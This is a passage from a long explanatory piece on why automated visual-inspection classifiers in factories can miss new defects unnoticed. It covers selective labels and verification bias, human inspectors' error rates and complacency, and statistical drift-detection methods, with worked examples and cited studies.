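Suppose die wear adds 100 defective parts a day to the usual 100. The new ones have burrs slightly over the limit, which the model can barely distinguish from good edges, so it catches only 5 of them. It still catches 95 of the usual 100.

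| | Sharp die | Worn die |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts made | 100 | 200 |
| Defects caught | 95 | 100 |
| Escapes | 5 | 100 |
| Recall | 95% | 50% |
| False rejects | 198 | 196 |
| Rejects in all | 293 | 296 |
| Rejects truly defective | 32% | 34% |

The plant's dashboard shows only the last three rows and the number of defects caught. Chance alone moves the daily reject count up or down by about 17 (roughly the square root of 293), so nobody watching would notice three extra rejects. Even if nothing else on the line changed, it would take about four months of daily counts to see the difference clearly. Meanwhile, one accepted part in 97 is defective, compared with one in about 1,940 before.

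The reject count stays almost flat whenever a model keeps catching the kinds of defect it already detects and rejects a new kind at nearly the same rate as good parts. It is therefore no coincidence that recall halves in this example as the defect share doubles. If the model caught none of the new burrs, the reject count would be 291.

### Selective labels in courts and banks

Researchers who study bail decisions call the same difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) points out that a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases that defendant. The released defendants are not a random sample, so a model's performance on them is a poor estimate of its performance on all defendants.

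Bail differs from inspection because a court learns the outcome for the people it releases, while a factory learns it for the parts it holds back. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a situation closer to a factory's, where the outcome becomes known only if a person has predicted trouble. A model trained on such cases estimates *P*(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), where *D* = 1 means that the person predicted trouble, instead of *P*(*Y* | *X*). A defect classifier trained on review-station labels would likewise learn which suspicious-looking parts are defective, but nothing about the parts that did not look suspicious.

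In a factory, the model itself determines which outcomes are visible. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), which deals with models whose decisions influence the data they later receive, gives the rule that the outcome *Y* is visible only if *f*(*X*) ≥ *τ*, where *f* is the model's score and *τ* the threshold. For a bank, meeting the threshold means granting the loan, while for the example line it means rejecting the part.

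That difference from the courtroom makes one problem easier and another worse. A judge may react to something in the defendant's manner that no database records, so two defendants with identical files can differ in ways the researcher cannot see. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to calculate a model's performance exactly if two conditions hold. Which cases get labels must not depend on unrecorded information, and every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. Without these conditions, its method can sometimes still give a range.

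The example line meets the first condition, since the software rejects parts on the score alone. It fails the second because a part below the threshold has no chance of reaching the review station. The range for recall is 1% to 100%, which is too wide to be useful.

*The Selective Labels Problem* offers a partial solution for courts, called contraction, which uses differences between judges. If some judges release more defendants than others, their cases provide outcomes that are missing from the stricter judges' cases. A model with a fixed threshold provides no such variation, but an engineer could create some by lowering the threshold for a day. On the sharp die, the lower threshold in the earlier table would reveal three of the five daily escapes. On the worn die, if the burrs' scores form a bell curve as wide as the others, it would reveal only about 9 of the 100. Most of the new burrs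 score too much like good parts for a slightly lower threshold to catch them.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers ran into this problem decades earlier. To find out how well a blood test detects prostate cancer, a doctor has to compare it with a biopsy, but usually only men with a high test result get one. Cronin and Vickers (2008) explain the resulting verification bias with an invented screening programme for 500 patients, in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease.

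Counting only the biopsied patients, the scan found 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 91%. But doctors examined three quarters of the abnormal group and only a tenth of the normal one. A correction published by Begg and Greenes scales each group up to its full size:

cases with abnormal scans = 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67

cases with normal scans = 400 × 5/40 = 50

corrected sensitivity = 67/(67 + 50) ≈ 57%

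The scan misses more than two cases in five, although the uncorrected figure suggested that it missed one in eleven.

A factory that checks only rejected parts is in a worse position than this hospital. The model rejected every part the factory has confirmed as defective, so the uncorrected recall is 100% on both the sharp die (95/95) and the worn one (100/100). The factory can't correct this figure either, because the second line of the calculation needs the share of checked accepted parts that are defective, which is 0/0 when none have been checked. An audit sample of accepted parts would supply that share.

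However, small samples leave the corrected figure very uncertain. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also re-examined a study that found no missed cases with a human papillomavirus test and so reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%.

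De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, note, however, that if the decision to verify depends only on the test result, the predictive values, which include precision, are unbiased even though sensitivity is not. The dashboard's 34% precision on the worn die is therefore correct, but it does not measure how many defects the line is shipping.

Researchers have often overlooked verification bias in published studies of test accuracy. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias, and a later review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals. Production managers have less time and no peer reviewers, so they are unlikely to be better at noticing it.

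### Fewer rejects and high confidence

The reject rate can fall because the line is making fewer defective parts or because the classifier is missing more of them. On the example line, it would fall if the plant repaired a die and halved the number of defective parts. It would also fall if the number of defective parts stayed the same but recall dropped to 50%.

| | Rejects | Rejects truly defective | Escapes |
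|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 293 | 32% | 5 |
| Half as many defects | about 247 | 19% | 2 or 3 |
| Recall falls to 50% | 248 | 20% | 50 |

Staff at the review station can hardly tell whether fewer parts are being flagged because fewer are defective or because the model is missing more defects. If the drop in flagged parts follows a maintenance programme or a new supplier contract, the manager responsible will naturally credit that. Checking the claim would require measuring parts the model accepted.

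The model's confidence is no better as a guide. The glass-bottle model made far more errors in production without giving more low-confidence predictions. Even if the example line's model became unsure about the new burrs, its average confidence would barely change. If confidence fell from 99% to 60% on each of the 95 additional escapes, the average over 10,000 parts would drop by less than 0.4 percentage points. Abbassi and colleagues accept that monitoring an inspection model's loss of performance requires the true labels, so they retrain at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a measured decline.

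### When the records do reveal drift

The records do show drift when it raises false rejects, because the review station counts those. Suppose harmless raised lines, like those on the bracket described earlier, lift the scores of all good parts by half a standard deviation but leave those of defective parts unchanged. False rejects triple to 594 a day and total rejects reach 689. The reviewer finds only 14% of the rejected parts defective and will probably complain before the end of the shift.

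What happens next may be worse than the drift. The quickest way to satisfy the reviewer is to raise the threshold until false rejects are back at 198:

| | Rejects | Rejects truly defective | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lines appear | 293 | 32% | 5 |
| Lines appear | 689 | 14% | 5 |
| Plant raises the threshold | 285 | 31% | 13 |
| New die, threshold unchanged | 140 | 62% | 13 |

After the adjustment, the dashboard looks almost the same as it did at the start, but 13 defective parts escape each day instead of 5. When the plant later installs a new die, the lines disappear and the figures look better than ever. Nobody has a reason to lower the threshold again, so the plant keeps shipping the extra defects. Complaints only ever raise the threshold, because reviewers handle every false reject and never see the escapes.

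Raising the threshold can still be the right decision, but plant staff need to know how many more defects escape as a result, and they can't get that number from the review station.

A more detailed record could also reveal the worn die. In that example, the review station receives five parts a day with tall burrs, up from none. These are hard to notice in a total of 296 rejects, but they would be obvious in a tally by type of defect. This works only if the model flags at least a few of the parts with new defects, the reviewer recognises those defects even if the model flagged the part for another reason, and the form has a place to record them.

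### What assemblers and customers report, and when

Escaped defects eventually produce evidence outside the inspection records. Assembly is the fastest source, but assemblers find only the defects that interfere with their work. They will miss a burr that slowly cuts into a seal or a cable, and the manufacturer will learn of it from a warranty claim, if at all.

Complaints can be a sensitive signal, but they arrive late. If one escape in twenty leads to a complaint, the worn die raises complaints from one every four days to five a day, while the reject count rises by 1%. If a claim comes in six months after production, the plant will have reground the punch two to eight times since it made that part, assuming 10,000 parts a day and the wear rates estimated earlier. An engineer who checks today's parts may therefore find nothing wrong. To trace the fault to a worn edge, the plant needs a date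 or serial number on the part and a log of the die's condition when the part was made.

Hyundai's recall of 143,472 Santa Fe cars illustrates how slowly warranty claims can reveal a defect. Dealership Guy's *Hyundai is recalling over 140K Santa Fe SUVs* (2025) reports that the cars left the Alabama plant between December 2023 and January 2025, and that Hyundai estimates about 1% have the defect, a badly installed rear-view camera. AutoInformed reports that routine monitoring of warranty claims led Hyundai to test 21 cameras between March and June 2025, and some had cracked solder near the wiring. Hyundai recalled the cars in November 2025, almost two years after the first of them left the plant. Line cameras look for surface flaws, not solder cracks, so the case is evidence about the delay but not about inspection models.

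Official recall histories leave out part of this delay. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) collected the chronologies of 2,120 US car recalls from 2009 to 2018 and measured the time from when the manufacturer became aware of the defect to the recall. This measure excludes the months when defective cars were leaving the factory and nobody knew.

A lack of customer complaints is also weaker evidence than it seems. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray and those who tested negative a phone call 7 to 10 days later. The study treated the two checks as equivalent. But 181 patients who tested negative also had an X-ray, and correcting the figures with those X-rays showed that a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported and fell short of the 97% that doctors wanted. A plant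 makes the same mistake when it measures its rejected parts with a gauge but judges its accepted parts by whether customers complain.

A Tesla recall from May 2026 shows how little customers may report when a visual check fails. Every car needs a certification label with its weight specifications, and an automated vision-scanning tool checks for it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V315* (2026), Tesla's filing with the US road-safety regulator, a routine internal audit at the Fremont factory found a car without a label on 17 April. Tesla then discovered that the scanning tool was "performing inconsistently". The recall covers 14,575 Model Y cars built from November 2024 to April 2026, and Tesla estimates that 45% of them, or about 6,560, lack the label. By 13 May it had identified no warranty claims or field reports that might be related.

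The filing leaves out why the tool became inconsistent and whether it used a trained model, and a missing label has nothing to do with die wear. Few owners would look for a label, so a cracked bracket would probably produce more complaints. Still, several thousand cars with a defect visible to the naked eye got past an automatic check, and somebody discovered the problem by looking at a car that should already have passed. Tesla took 24 days from that discovery to decide on a recall. The Fremont factory repaired its scanner and added manual checks on the day of the audit. The Texas factory started manual checks four days later, more than two weeks before it repaired its own scanner.

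## What human inspectors noticed, and what is lost when they leave

When people inspected every part by hand, they also looked at the parts they accepted, so an inspector could be the first to notice a new defect. How often that happened depends on how much inspectors see, which engineers tend to overestimate. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, See, Drury and colleagues complain that the engineers who design a product often also write its inspection procedure, assuming that inspectors will catch everything.

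### How many defects inspectors miss

Visual inspectors typically have error rates of 20% to 30%, a figure that See and colleagues take from a 1975 work by Drury and Fox. The rate gets as low as one error in 1,000 only in very simple tasks. Inspectors usually miss defects much more often than they reject good parts.

*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports a test of 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry on 140 parts with eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones. According to the paper, such a high scrap rate is unusual in visual inspection.

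Inspectors also disagree with one another. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) summarises See's earlier review of research since the 1950s, which concluded that no defect is detected by every inspector and that detection varies over time. In early results from See's experiment, accuracy ranged from about 10% to about 90% depending on the type of defect, although the inspectors had trained to 90% accuracy beforehand. They spent about a minute on each part.

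This is hard to solve by hiring better inspectors. Ann Speed, one of See's co-authors, studied more than 1,000 airport screeners and found no test, or group of tests, that explained more than 4% of the variation in their accuracy.

Fatigue makes inspectors less accurate. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours of continuous visual inspection. A contributor to Quality Magazine recalls a submarine repair in which crews worked 12-hour shifts for about two months. About half of the X-ray film readings they made between midnight and 5 a.m. were wrong, so final acceptance of films shot at night had to wait for the fresh crew. That error rate is one person's recollection and was not measured under controlled conditions.

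### Why people miss rare defects

Factory defects are rare, and people are worse at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied even rarer targets using data from millions of searches in a game. Players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

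*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that rarity also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. Remedies have mostly been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments that tried several, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only measure that helped was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether their answers were right, but it also increased false alarms.

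*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) gives a more optimistic account, in which people respond faster when targets are rare and can correct many of the resulting misses if given the chance. An inspector at a bench can pick a part up again, but one watching a conveyor may not be able to. Hasty responses therefore probably explain only some misses, and the share depends on how the plant organises the work.

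### Finds rise from 4 to 80 a day

An inspector who misses one defect in five can still give a clear warning of drift. Suppose inspectors on the example line of 10,000 parts a day check every part the model accepts and catch 80% of the defective ones, which See gives as the industry average.

With the sharp die, the model misses 5 defective parts a day and the inspectors find 4 of them. With the worn die, the model misses 100 and the inspectors find 80. The other 20 reach the customer, but the inspectors' daily finds have increased twentyfold, while the model's reject count has risen by only 1%.

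The warning would come well before the die reached that condition. If inspectors find 4 defects a day on average, they will find 10 or more on about three days a year by chance alone. A plant that investigates whenever the count reaches 10 would usually react once 12 or 13 defective parts a day were getting past the model.

The 80% figure may be too high for this job. With the sharp die, only 0.05% of accepted parts are defective, so defects are rarer than the items that Mitroff and Biggs's players mostly missed. The defects that get past a model may also be harder than average for people to see. The table shows how much these doubts matter.

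| What the inspectors catch | Finds a day, sharp die | Finds a day, worn die |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of all defects | 4 | 80 |
| 27% while defects are very rare, 80% once they are common | 1 | 80 |
| 80% of familiar defects, 10% of the new burrs | 4 | 13 or 14 |

The inspectors' count would more than triple even if they caught only a tenth of the new burrs. If they caught none, the count would stay at 4 and there would be no warning.

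False rejects can hide the warning too. If the inspectors wrongly reject 1% of the good parts they check, their total rejects rise from about 101 to 176 a day, which is still easy to see. If they wrongly reject 35%, as in See's experiment, the total rises from about 3,400 to 3,441, an increase smaller than the normal day-to-day variation. To see the change, the plant would have to check the rejects with a gauge, which is impractical for 3,400 parts a day.

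### What an inspector does besides accept or reject

Plants use human inspectors partly because nobody can list every defect in advance. Tait and Harding (2016), in *Design of an aid to visual inspection workstation*, point out that some defects appear only once or twice a year. At two a year, collecting 300 examples for a classifier would take 150 years. An inspector who sees the half-moon mark from a chipped punch for the first time can recognise it as strange and put the part aside without knowing the cause.

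Inspectors do not reliably notice defects they have not been told to look for. Johnson, Fletcher and colleagues, in *How and Why We Need to Capture Tacit Knowledge in Manufacturing*, cite laboratory studies in which people detected fewer faults when they had to look for more types of fault. An inspector with a long list of known defects may well overlook one that is not on it.

Inspectors also handle the part. Modern Casting's *Modeling the Inspection Task* describes how experienced casting inspectors always place the part the same way and then follow a practised sequence of movements. Johnson and colleagues add that inspectors use touch and sound as well as sight.

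In the earlier burr example, the images do not show height. An inspector who tilts the part or runs a gloved finger along the edge gets some information about height, and may notice that burrs from the worn die feel different.

An inspector can also find out why a part looks odd. Suppose the half-moon mark appears on every part from one press after the morning break. The inspector asks the die setter, who installs and adjusts the dies, what has changed. The die setter checks the punch, finds the chip and stops the press. The model might reject the same parts, but nobody would know from its score to check the punch.

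These conversations also keep inspectors informed about the process. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants such as chemical works, describes operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. An inspector who hears at the start of a shift that a punch is due for regrinding knows to look closely at the cut edges.

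Much of this knowledge is never written down. Johnson and colleagues call it tacit knowledge, know-how that people build through practice and find hard to explain. They used systematic task analysis to record it in two British case studies of aerospace inspection. Inspectors needed tacit skills most where the written standard was vague or the task left more to their judgment. A plant that trains its model on the written standard alone may lose what its inspectors knew about the difficult cases.

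Finally, inspectors produce new labels. If they judge every part, the plant gets 10,000 labels a day, including labels for parts the model would have accepted. Some labels will be wrong, because an inspector who misses a defect labels the part as good. But if they catch 80% of the new burrs, the plant soon has hundreds of labelled examples of a defect that was missing from the original training images.

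### From full inspection to none

Plants can remove people in steps. In the mildest step, inspectors get a model's advice but still judge every part. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested this arrangement with the workers of one shift at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker judged 200 product images, each shown with a picture of a faultless product and a score from the model between 0 and 100. Workers randomly assigned to one group also got an explanation in the form of a heat map showing where the model suspected a defect.

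| | Defects caught | Good products passed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.9% | 98.3% |
| Workers with the score | 82.0% | 95.2% |
| Workers with the score and heat map | 93.0% | 99.6% |

The last column follows from the published balanced accuracies, which average the two shares. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model alone, partly because they overruled 6.5% of its correct predictions. But they also overruled 86.4% of its wrong predictions, and the group with heat maps overruled 96.9%, so people who looked at the product could see most of the model's mistakes.

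The Siemens workers took about 5 seconds to judge each image. At that rate, inspecting 10,000 parts a day would take about 14 hours of work. See's inspectors needed a minute per part, which would raise the total to 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts.

The next step is to have people check only the parts the model rejects. This reduces the work on the example line to 293 parts a day, about a third of them defective, so reviewers no longer have the problem of looking for rare defects. But the plant stops getting human labels for accepted parts, and nobody touches those parts during inspection any more.

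Jourdan and colleagues suggest a partial exception, in which a person also checks parts that the model classifies with low confidence, including some it accepts. But most of the wrong predictions on the stick and bottle lines had high confidence, so this check would have missed them.

In the last step, the software sends rejects straight to scrap or to a second machine. The plant then has only the model's scores and decisions, so it no longer knows which rejects were defective or why. A rise in rejects could come from worse parts, a dirty lens or a new surface finish.

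The next table compares these arrangements before and after the die wears, assuming that people catch 80% of the defects in the parts they inspect and that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Arrangement | Escapes a day, sharp die | Escapes a day, worn die | What the plant can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inspect every part without a model | 20 | 40 | Defects found rise from 80 to 160 |
| People check every part the model accepts | 1 | 20 | Defects among accepted parts rise from 4 to 80 |
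| People check only the model's rejects | 5 | 100 | Confirmed defects rise from 95 to 100 |
| Nobody checks | 5 | 100 | Rejects rise from 293 to 296 |

On its own, the model lets through 15 fewer defective parts a day than people do while the die is sharp, and 60 more once the die is badly worn. Over a long period, it would let through fewer defective parts than people would if the die was this worn on fewer than one day in five. NASA training slides describe the same trade-off in general terms, with more automation bringing greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

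### Complacency and lost skill among people who remain

A plant may keep an inspector on the line to check that the model is working. This job is different from inspecting parts and probably harder. See and colleagues warn that automation can turn active inspection into passive supervision, in which people find it harder to stay alert.

Bainbridge argues that monitoring an automated process is close to impossible. She cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. The usual solution is an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

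She also thinks that skill fades without frequent use, and that people develop it only by acting and seeing the results. The first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand and can draw on that experience, but their successors never acquire it. In inspection, someone who spent ten years handling brackets may still notice an odd edge from across the room. A new employee who has only cleared the model's rejects has handled far fewer good parts and may not know how a normal edge feels.

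*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment on inspectors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

The light guide plate inspectors described earlier, who may cover several lines, seem to work under these conditions. They have little reason to look at a plate unless the warning lamp changes colour.

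Parasuraman and Manzey also describe automation bias, which makes people miss problems the system fails to report and follow the system's advice when that advice is wrong. Training and instructions do not prevent it, and it can also affect teams, so a plant cannot assume that a second reviewer will correct the first one's errors.

The Siemens experiment makes people look like better checkers, but the workers there had to judge every image and the test lasted at most 35 minutes, so it cannot show how carefully they would look after the model had been right for six months. In Senoner and colleagues' second experiment, 113 radiologists overruled only 57.7% of the model's wrong predictions when they saw its score, and 50.8% when they also saw a heat map. An explanation that helps factory workers notice errors may not help in another task.

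*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning for Visual Inspection* (2023) points out that there is little research on how people and models should work together in factory inspection. Inspectors plausibly lose skill in the way Bainbridge describes, but her examples come from process control and aviation.

### Inspectors' standards also drift

The rise from 4 to 80 finds depends on inspectors applying the same standard throughout. Johnson and colleagues warn that when instructions are unclear, inspectors develop their own criteria, which can drift over time.

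Pharmaceutical Technology (2010) describes a case in which inspectors checking stoppers for spots became too strict. They had no reference for comparison, so they eventually counted any visible dot as a defect. Some spots were so small that supervisors could not see them even when an inspector pointed them out. The company agreed on a minimum size and gave each inspector a printed chart of spot sizes. Within one shift, the share of stoppers rejected for spots fell back to 2–5%.

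As a die wears, the greater danger is that inspectors become too lenient. Suppose burrs grow by 0.001 mm every 1,000 strokes, as in the earlier example. An inspector who compares each part with the previous few hundred would have to spot a difference of less than 0.001 mm, which nobody could do by eye. If the inspector's idea of a normal edge shifts along with the burrs, finds could stay at 4 a day while escapes rise.

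Experiments on rarity suggest that standards can move in either direction. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the low-prevalence effect, in which people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, with prevalence-induced concept change, in which they count more things as targets as clear examples become scarce. The second effect resembles what happened with the stoppers. On a worn die, inspectors could do the reverse and stop regarding small burrs as defects once many parts have them.

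Differences between people can also look like drift. Jourdan and colleagues include operators' preferences and training among the sources of change in manufacturing data. If a stricter inspector takes over the night shift, reported defects may rise even though the parts are the same. Social pressure also affects inspection, according to See and colleagues. For example, an inspector may hesitate to report a problem that would stop the press.

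### Gauges, die setters and assemblers may notice first

A gauge can give an earlier warning than an inspector when the dimension is one that somebody measures. Drury, in his part of the paper with See, explains the principle of statistical process control, which is that if the process average has moved, defects will become more common, even if nobody has found one yet. Suppose a technician measures a few burrs each shift and their average height rises from 0.05 to 0.08 mm, with a limit of 0.10 mm. The plant can regrind the punch before it makes a defective part. An inspector who only accepts or rejects parts would have nothing to report yet.

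Drury adds that human inspection becomes ineffective when only about one part in a million is defective. An inspector checking 10,000 parts a day would encounter a defective part about once every 100 days, and might miss it.

Die setters can also detect wear without looking at many parts. When they take a punch out for regrinding, they can see a chipped corner or measure the edge radius. If the plant regrinds on schedule, it may correct ordinary wear before any inspector notices it. Assemblers also quickly find defects that interfere with their work.

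These alternatives work best for problems that somebody expected. A gauge that measures burr height will not detect a scratch in the middle of the panel, and a punch can chip an hour after the die setter checked it. Human inspectors are therefore most likely to be the first to notice a defect when it is new, can be seen or felt, and is not something the plant measures.

Some older studies support combining people and machines. According to Drury, 1983 research on inspecting jet-engine roller bearings found that neither unaided people nor total automation was effective, and a 1993 study found that people, sensors and computers typically did better together than any of them did alone. Automation has improved a great deal since then, and at Siemens the model alone caught more defects than workers who saw only its score.

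None of these studies measured how long a plant takes to notice a worn die with and without inspectors. The claim that inspectors are the first to notice rests on how inspection works and on indirect evidence, such as the share of a model's mistakes that people can correct. That share was high in the Siemens experiment, but the workers had a picture of a faultless product beside every image. An inspector on a production line who can compare a part only with the last few hundred may not see that all of them have changed.

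## Detecting drift from images and model outputs alone

When nobody inspects the accepted parts any more, the easiest check is to have software compare current images with older ones. The plant already has the images, and the comparison needs no labels.

### The usual procedure

*Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps*, by Luys and Verbeke, divides most methods of this kind into four steps. The software first collects a reference window of images from a period when the line was running well, and a detection window of recent images. It then reduces each image to a smaller representation, such as the classifier's score or embedding. Next it measures how much the two windows differ, and finally raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit.

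Each image has to be reduced to fewer numbers because a 200-by-200-pixel image contains 40,000, and two-sample tests, which compare two sets of data, become less able to detect differences when each item has that many.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on one number per image, such as the score. Its statistic is

*D* = max<sub>z</sub> |*F*<sub>ref</sub>(*z*) − *F*<sub>new</sub>(*z*)|

where *F*<sub>ref</sub>(*z*) is the share of reference images that score *z* or less, and *F*<sub>new</sub>(*z*) is the same share for the new images. *D* is the largest gap between the two shares at any score. If 90% of the reference images score below 0.2 but only 75% of the new ones do, *D* is at least 0.15.

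Chance alone produces some gap. With 1,000 images in each set, *D* exceeds 0.061 in about 5% of comparisons even if nothing has changed. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one when both sets come from the same distribution. Many users raise an alarm when it falls below 5%.

An embedding contains many numbers, so the software has to run one such test on each. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less, the Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests. With 32 numbers, a test signals drift only if its p-value is below about 0.16%.

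Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares whole embeddings at once. It uses a similarity function, or kernel, *k*, which is 1 for two identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart, for example *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/*σ*). For two reference images *x* and *x*′ and two new images *y* and *y*′,

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity between images within the reference set, plus the average within the new set, minus twice the average between the sets. If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, the result is 0.18. Without drift, images from different sets would be about as similar as images from the same set, and the result would be close to zero. To test whether 0.18 could be due to chance, the software repeatedly shuffles all the images into two random groups, recalculates the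 result and counts how often it is at least as large.

### How many images a test needs

Many current comparisons of drift detectors build on *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which tested combinations of image representations and statistical tests on two public datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. The researchers changed some of the data, for example by adding noise to images, rotating them or removing examples of one class, and recorded how often each combination detected the change at the 5% significance level.

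Of eight ways to represent an image, the best overall was the list of class probabilities from an ordinary trained classifier, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each probability. This is convenient for a factory, whose classifier already computes them. The combination detected these shares of the changes:

| New images | Small changes | Medium changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 32% |
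| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Detection was also harder when the change affected only some of the images. When it affected one in ten, the same combination detected the change 25% of the time with 100 new images and 54% with 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that looking for individual outliers might work better in such cases.

A new defect usually affects far fewer than one part in ten. In the earlier worn-die example, 100 of the 10,000 parts made each day have a new kind of burr. Replacing 1% of the images can't change any share by more than one percentage point, so the true gap is at most 0.01, however strange the new parts look. That is below the limit of 0.019 for sets of 10,000 images. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take about 37,000 images in each set, and by then the press would have made about 370 parts with the new burr.

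If wear also changes the edges of the good parts, the gap could be much larger and the alarm could come much sooner, but mostly because of changes in the 9,800 good parts.

### Checking each accepted part for unfamiliar features

In *Supervising The Supervisor*, Banf and Steinhagen (2022) look for individual outliers. Their system checks whether the embedding of each part the classifier has accepted resembles the embeddings of the good training parts.

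They tested it on two public collections of steel-surface defects, NEU (1,800 images of six types) and X-SDD (1,360 images of seven). Neither contains images of good steel, so in each experiment they treated one type of defect as "good" and another as "defective". They trained a MobileNet classifier to separate the two, and it correctly classified at least 98% of the training and validation images. Then they gave it test images of all the remaining types, which a working inspection should reject.

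The classifiers misclassified 31% to 65% of these unfamiliar defects as good on X-SDD and 36% to 82% on NEU. Their high validation scores did not predict these errors.

The outlier detector is an isolation forest, a set of 100 random decision trees. Each tree picks one number in the embedding at random, splits the "good" training images at a random value of it, and keeps splitting until the images are separate or the tree reaches a depth limit. An unusual image ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. If *h*(*x*) is the number of splits needed to reach image *x*, the outlier score is

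*S*(*x*) = 2<sup>−E[*h*(*x*)]/*c*</sup>

where E is the average over the trees and *c* is the number of splits expected for an ordinary image. The score is about 0.5 for an ordinary image and approaches 1 for an extreme outlier.

Banf and Steinhagen set the limit 3.5 median absolute deviations from the median score of the "good" training images. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the scores from their own median, and a few extreme values barely affect it. On X-SDD, the results were:

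| Treated as good | Treated as defective | Unseen defects called good | Share of these flagged | Unseen defects missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing roll printing | Iron sheet ash | 48% | 89% | 5% |
| Finishing roll printing | Inclusion | 31% | 76% | 7% |
| Red iron sheet | Scratches | 65% | 49% | 33% |
| Temperature-system oxide scale | Plate-system oxide scale | 41% | 99% | Under 1% |
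| Iron sheet ash | Plate-system oxide scale | 58% | 97% | 2% |

The outlier detector used an embedding the classifier already computes and flagged 82% of the classifier's misses on average, and 95% on NEU, a substantial gain. When the embedding had 8 numbers instead of 1,024, the classifier stayed about as accurate, but the detector typically did poorly.

Banf and Steinhagen do not report how many good parts the detector would flag. If the outlier scores followed a bell curve, about 0.9% of good parts would exceed the limit, or roughly 90 a day on the example line, though the real number could well be higher. They also compared the outlier scores of "good" training images with those of new test images of the same type. The scores differed significantly on all five NEU pairs and three of the five X-SDD pairs (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test). In those pairs, the detector scored new images differently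 even though they showed a familiar surface.

The task was also easier than finding a growing burr, because scratches and oxide scale look quite different from each other.

### A control chart for weld images

Factories have long used control charts to monitor measurements such as the diameter of a shaft. An operator plots the average of each small batch and investigates when a point crosses a control limit. *VMLC* (Mascha, 2023) applies control charts to images at Osram Automotive, where a camera checks laser welds between an electrode and a contact fin.

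The plant had trained a 50-layer network on about 14,700 labelled images, around 4% of which showed defects. In production, it made mistakes on defects missing from the training set, such as two weld beads at once, and on images whose centre had moved because of mechanical variations.

Mascha added an autoencoder and used its reconstruction error to measure each image's distance from the training images. The software averages this distance over batches of 50 images. The control limit is three standard deviations above the mean of the batch averages for the training images. When a batch's average exceeds this limit, somebody has to repair or recalibrate the equipment.

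To test the system, he trained on half of the images and fed in the other half while shifting and rotating them by random amounts at random times. Each "repair" removed the distortion.

| Monitoring | Repairs | Balanced accuracy | Defective welds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 63.5% | 53.7% |
| Fixed intervals | 4 | 84.9% | 75.3% |
| Autoencoder distance | 4 | 96.2% | 92.5% |
| Fixed intervals | 14 | 93.0% | 86.9% |
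| Classifier confidence | 14 | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| Repair after every batch | 147 | 96.5% | 93.1% |
| No distortion | – | 97.1% | 94.4% |

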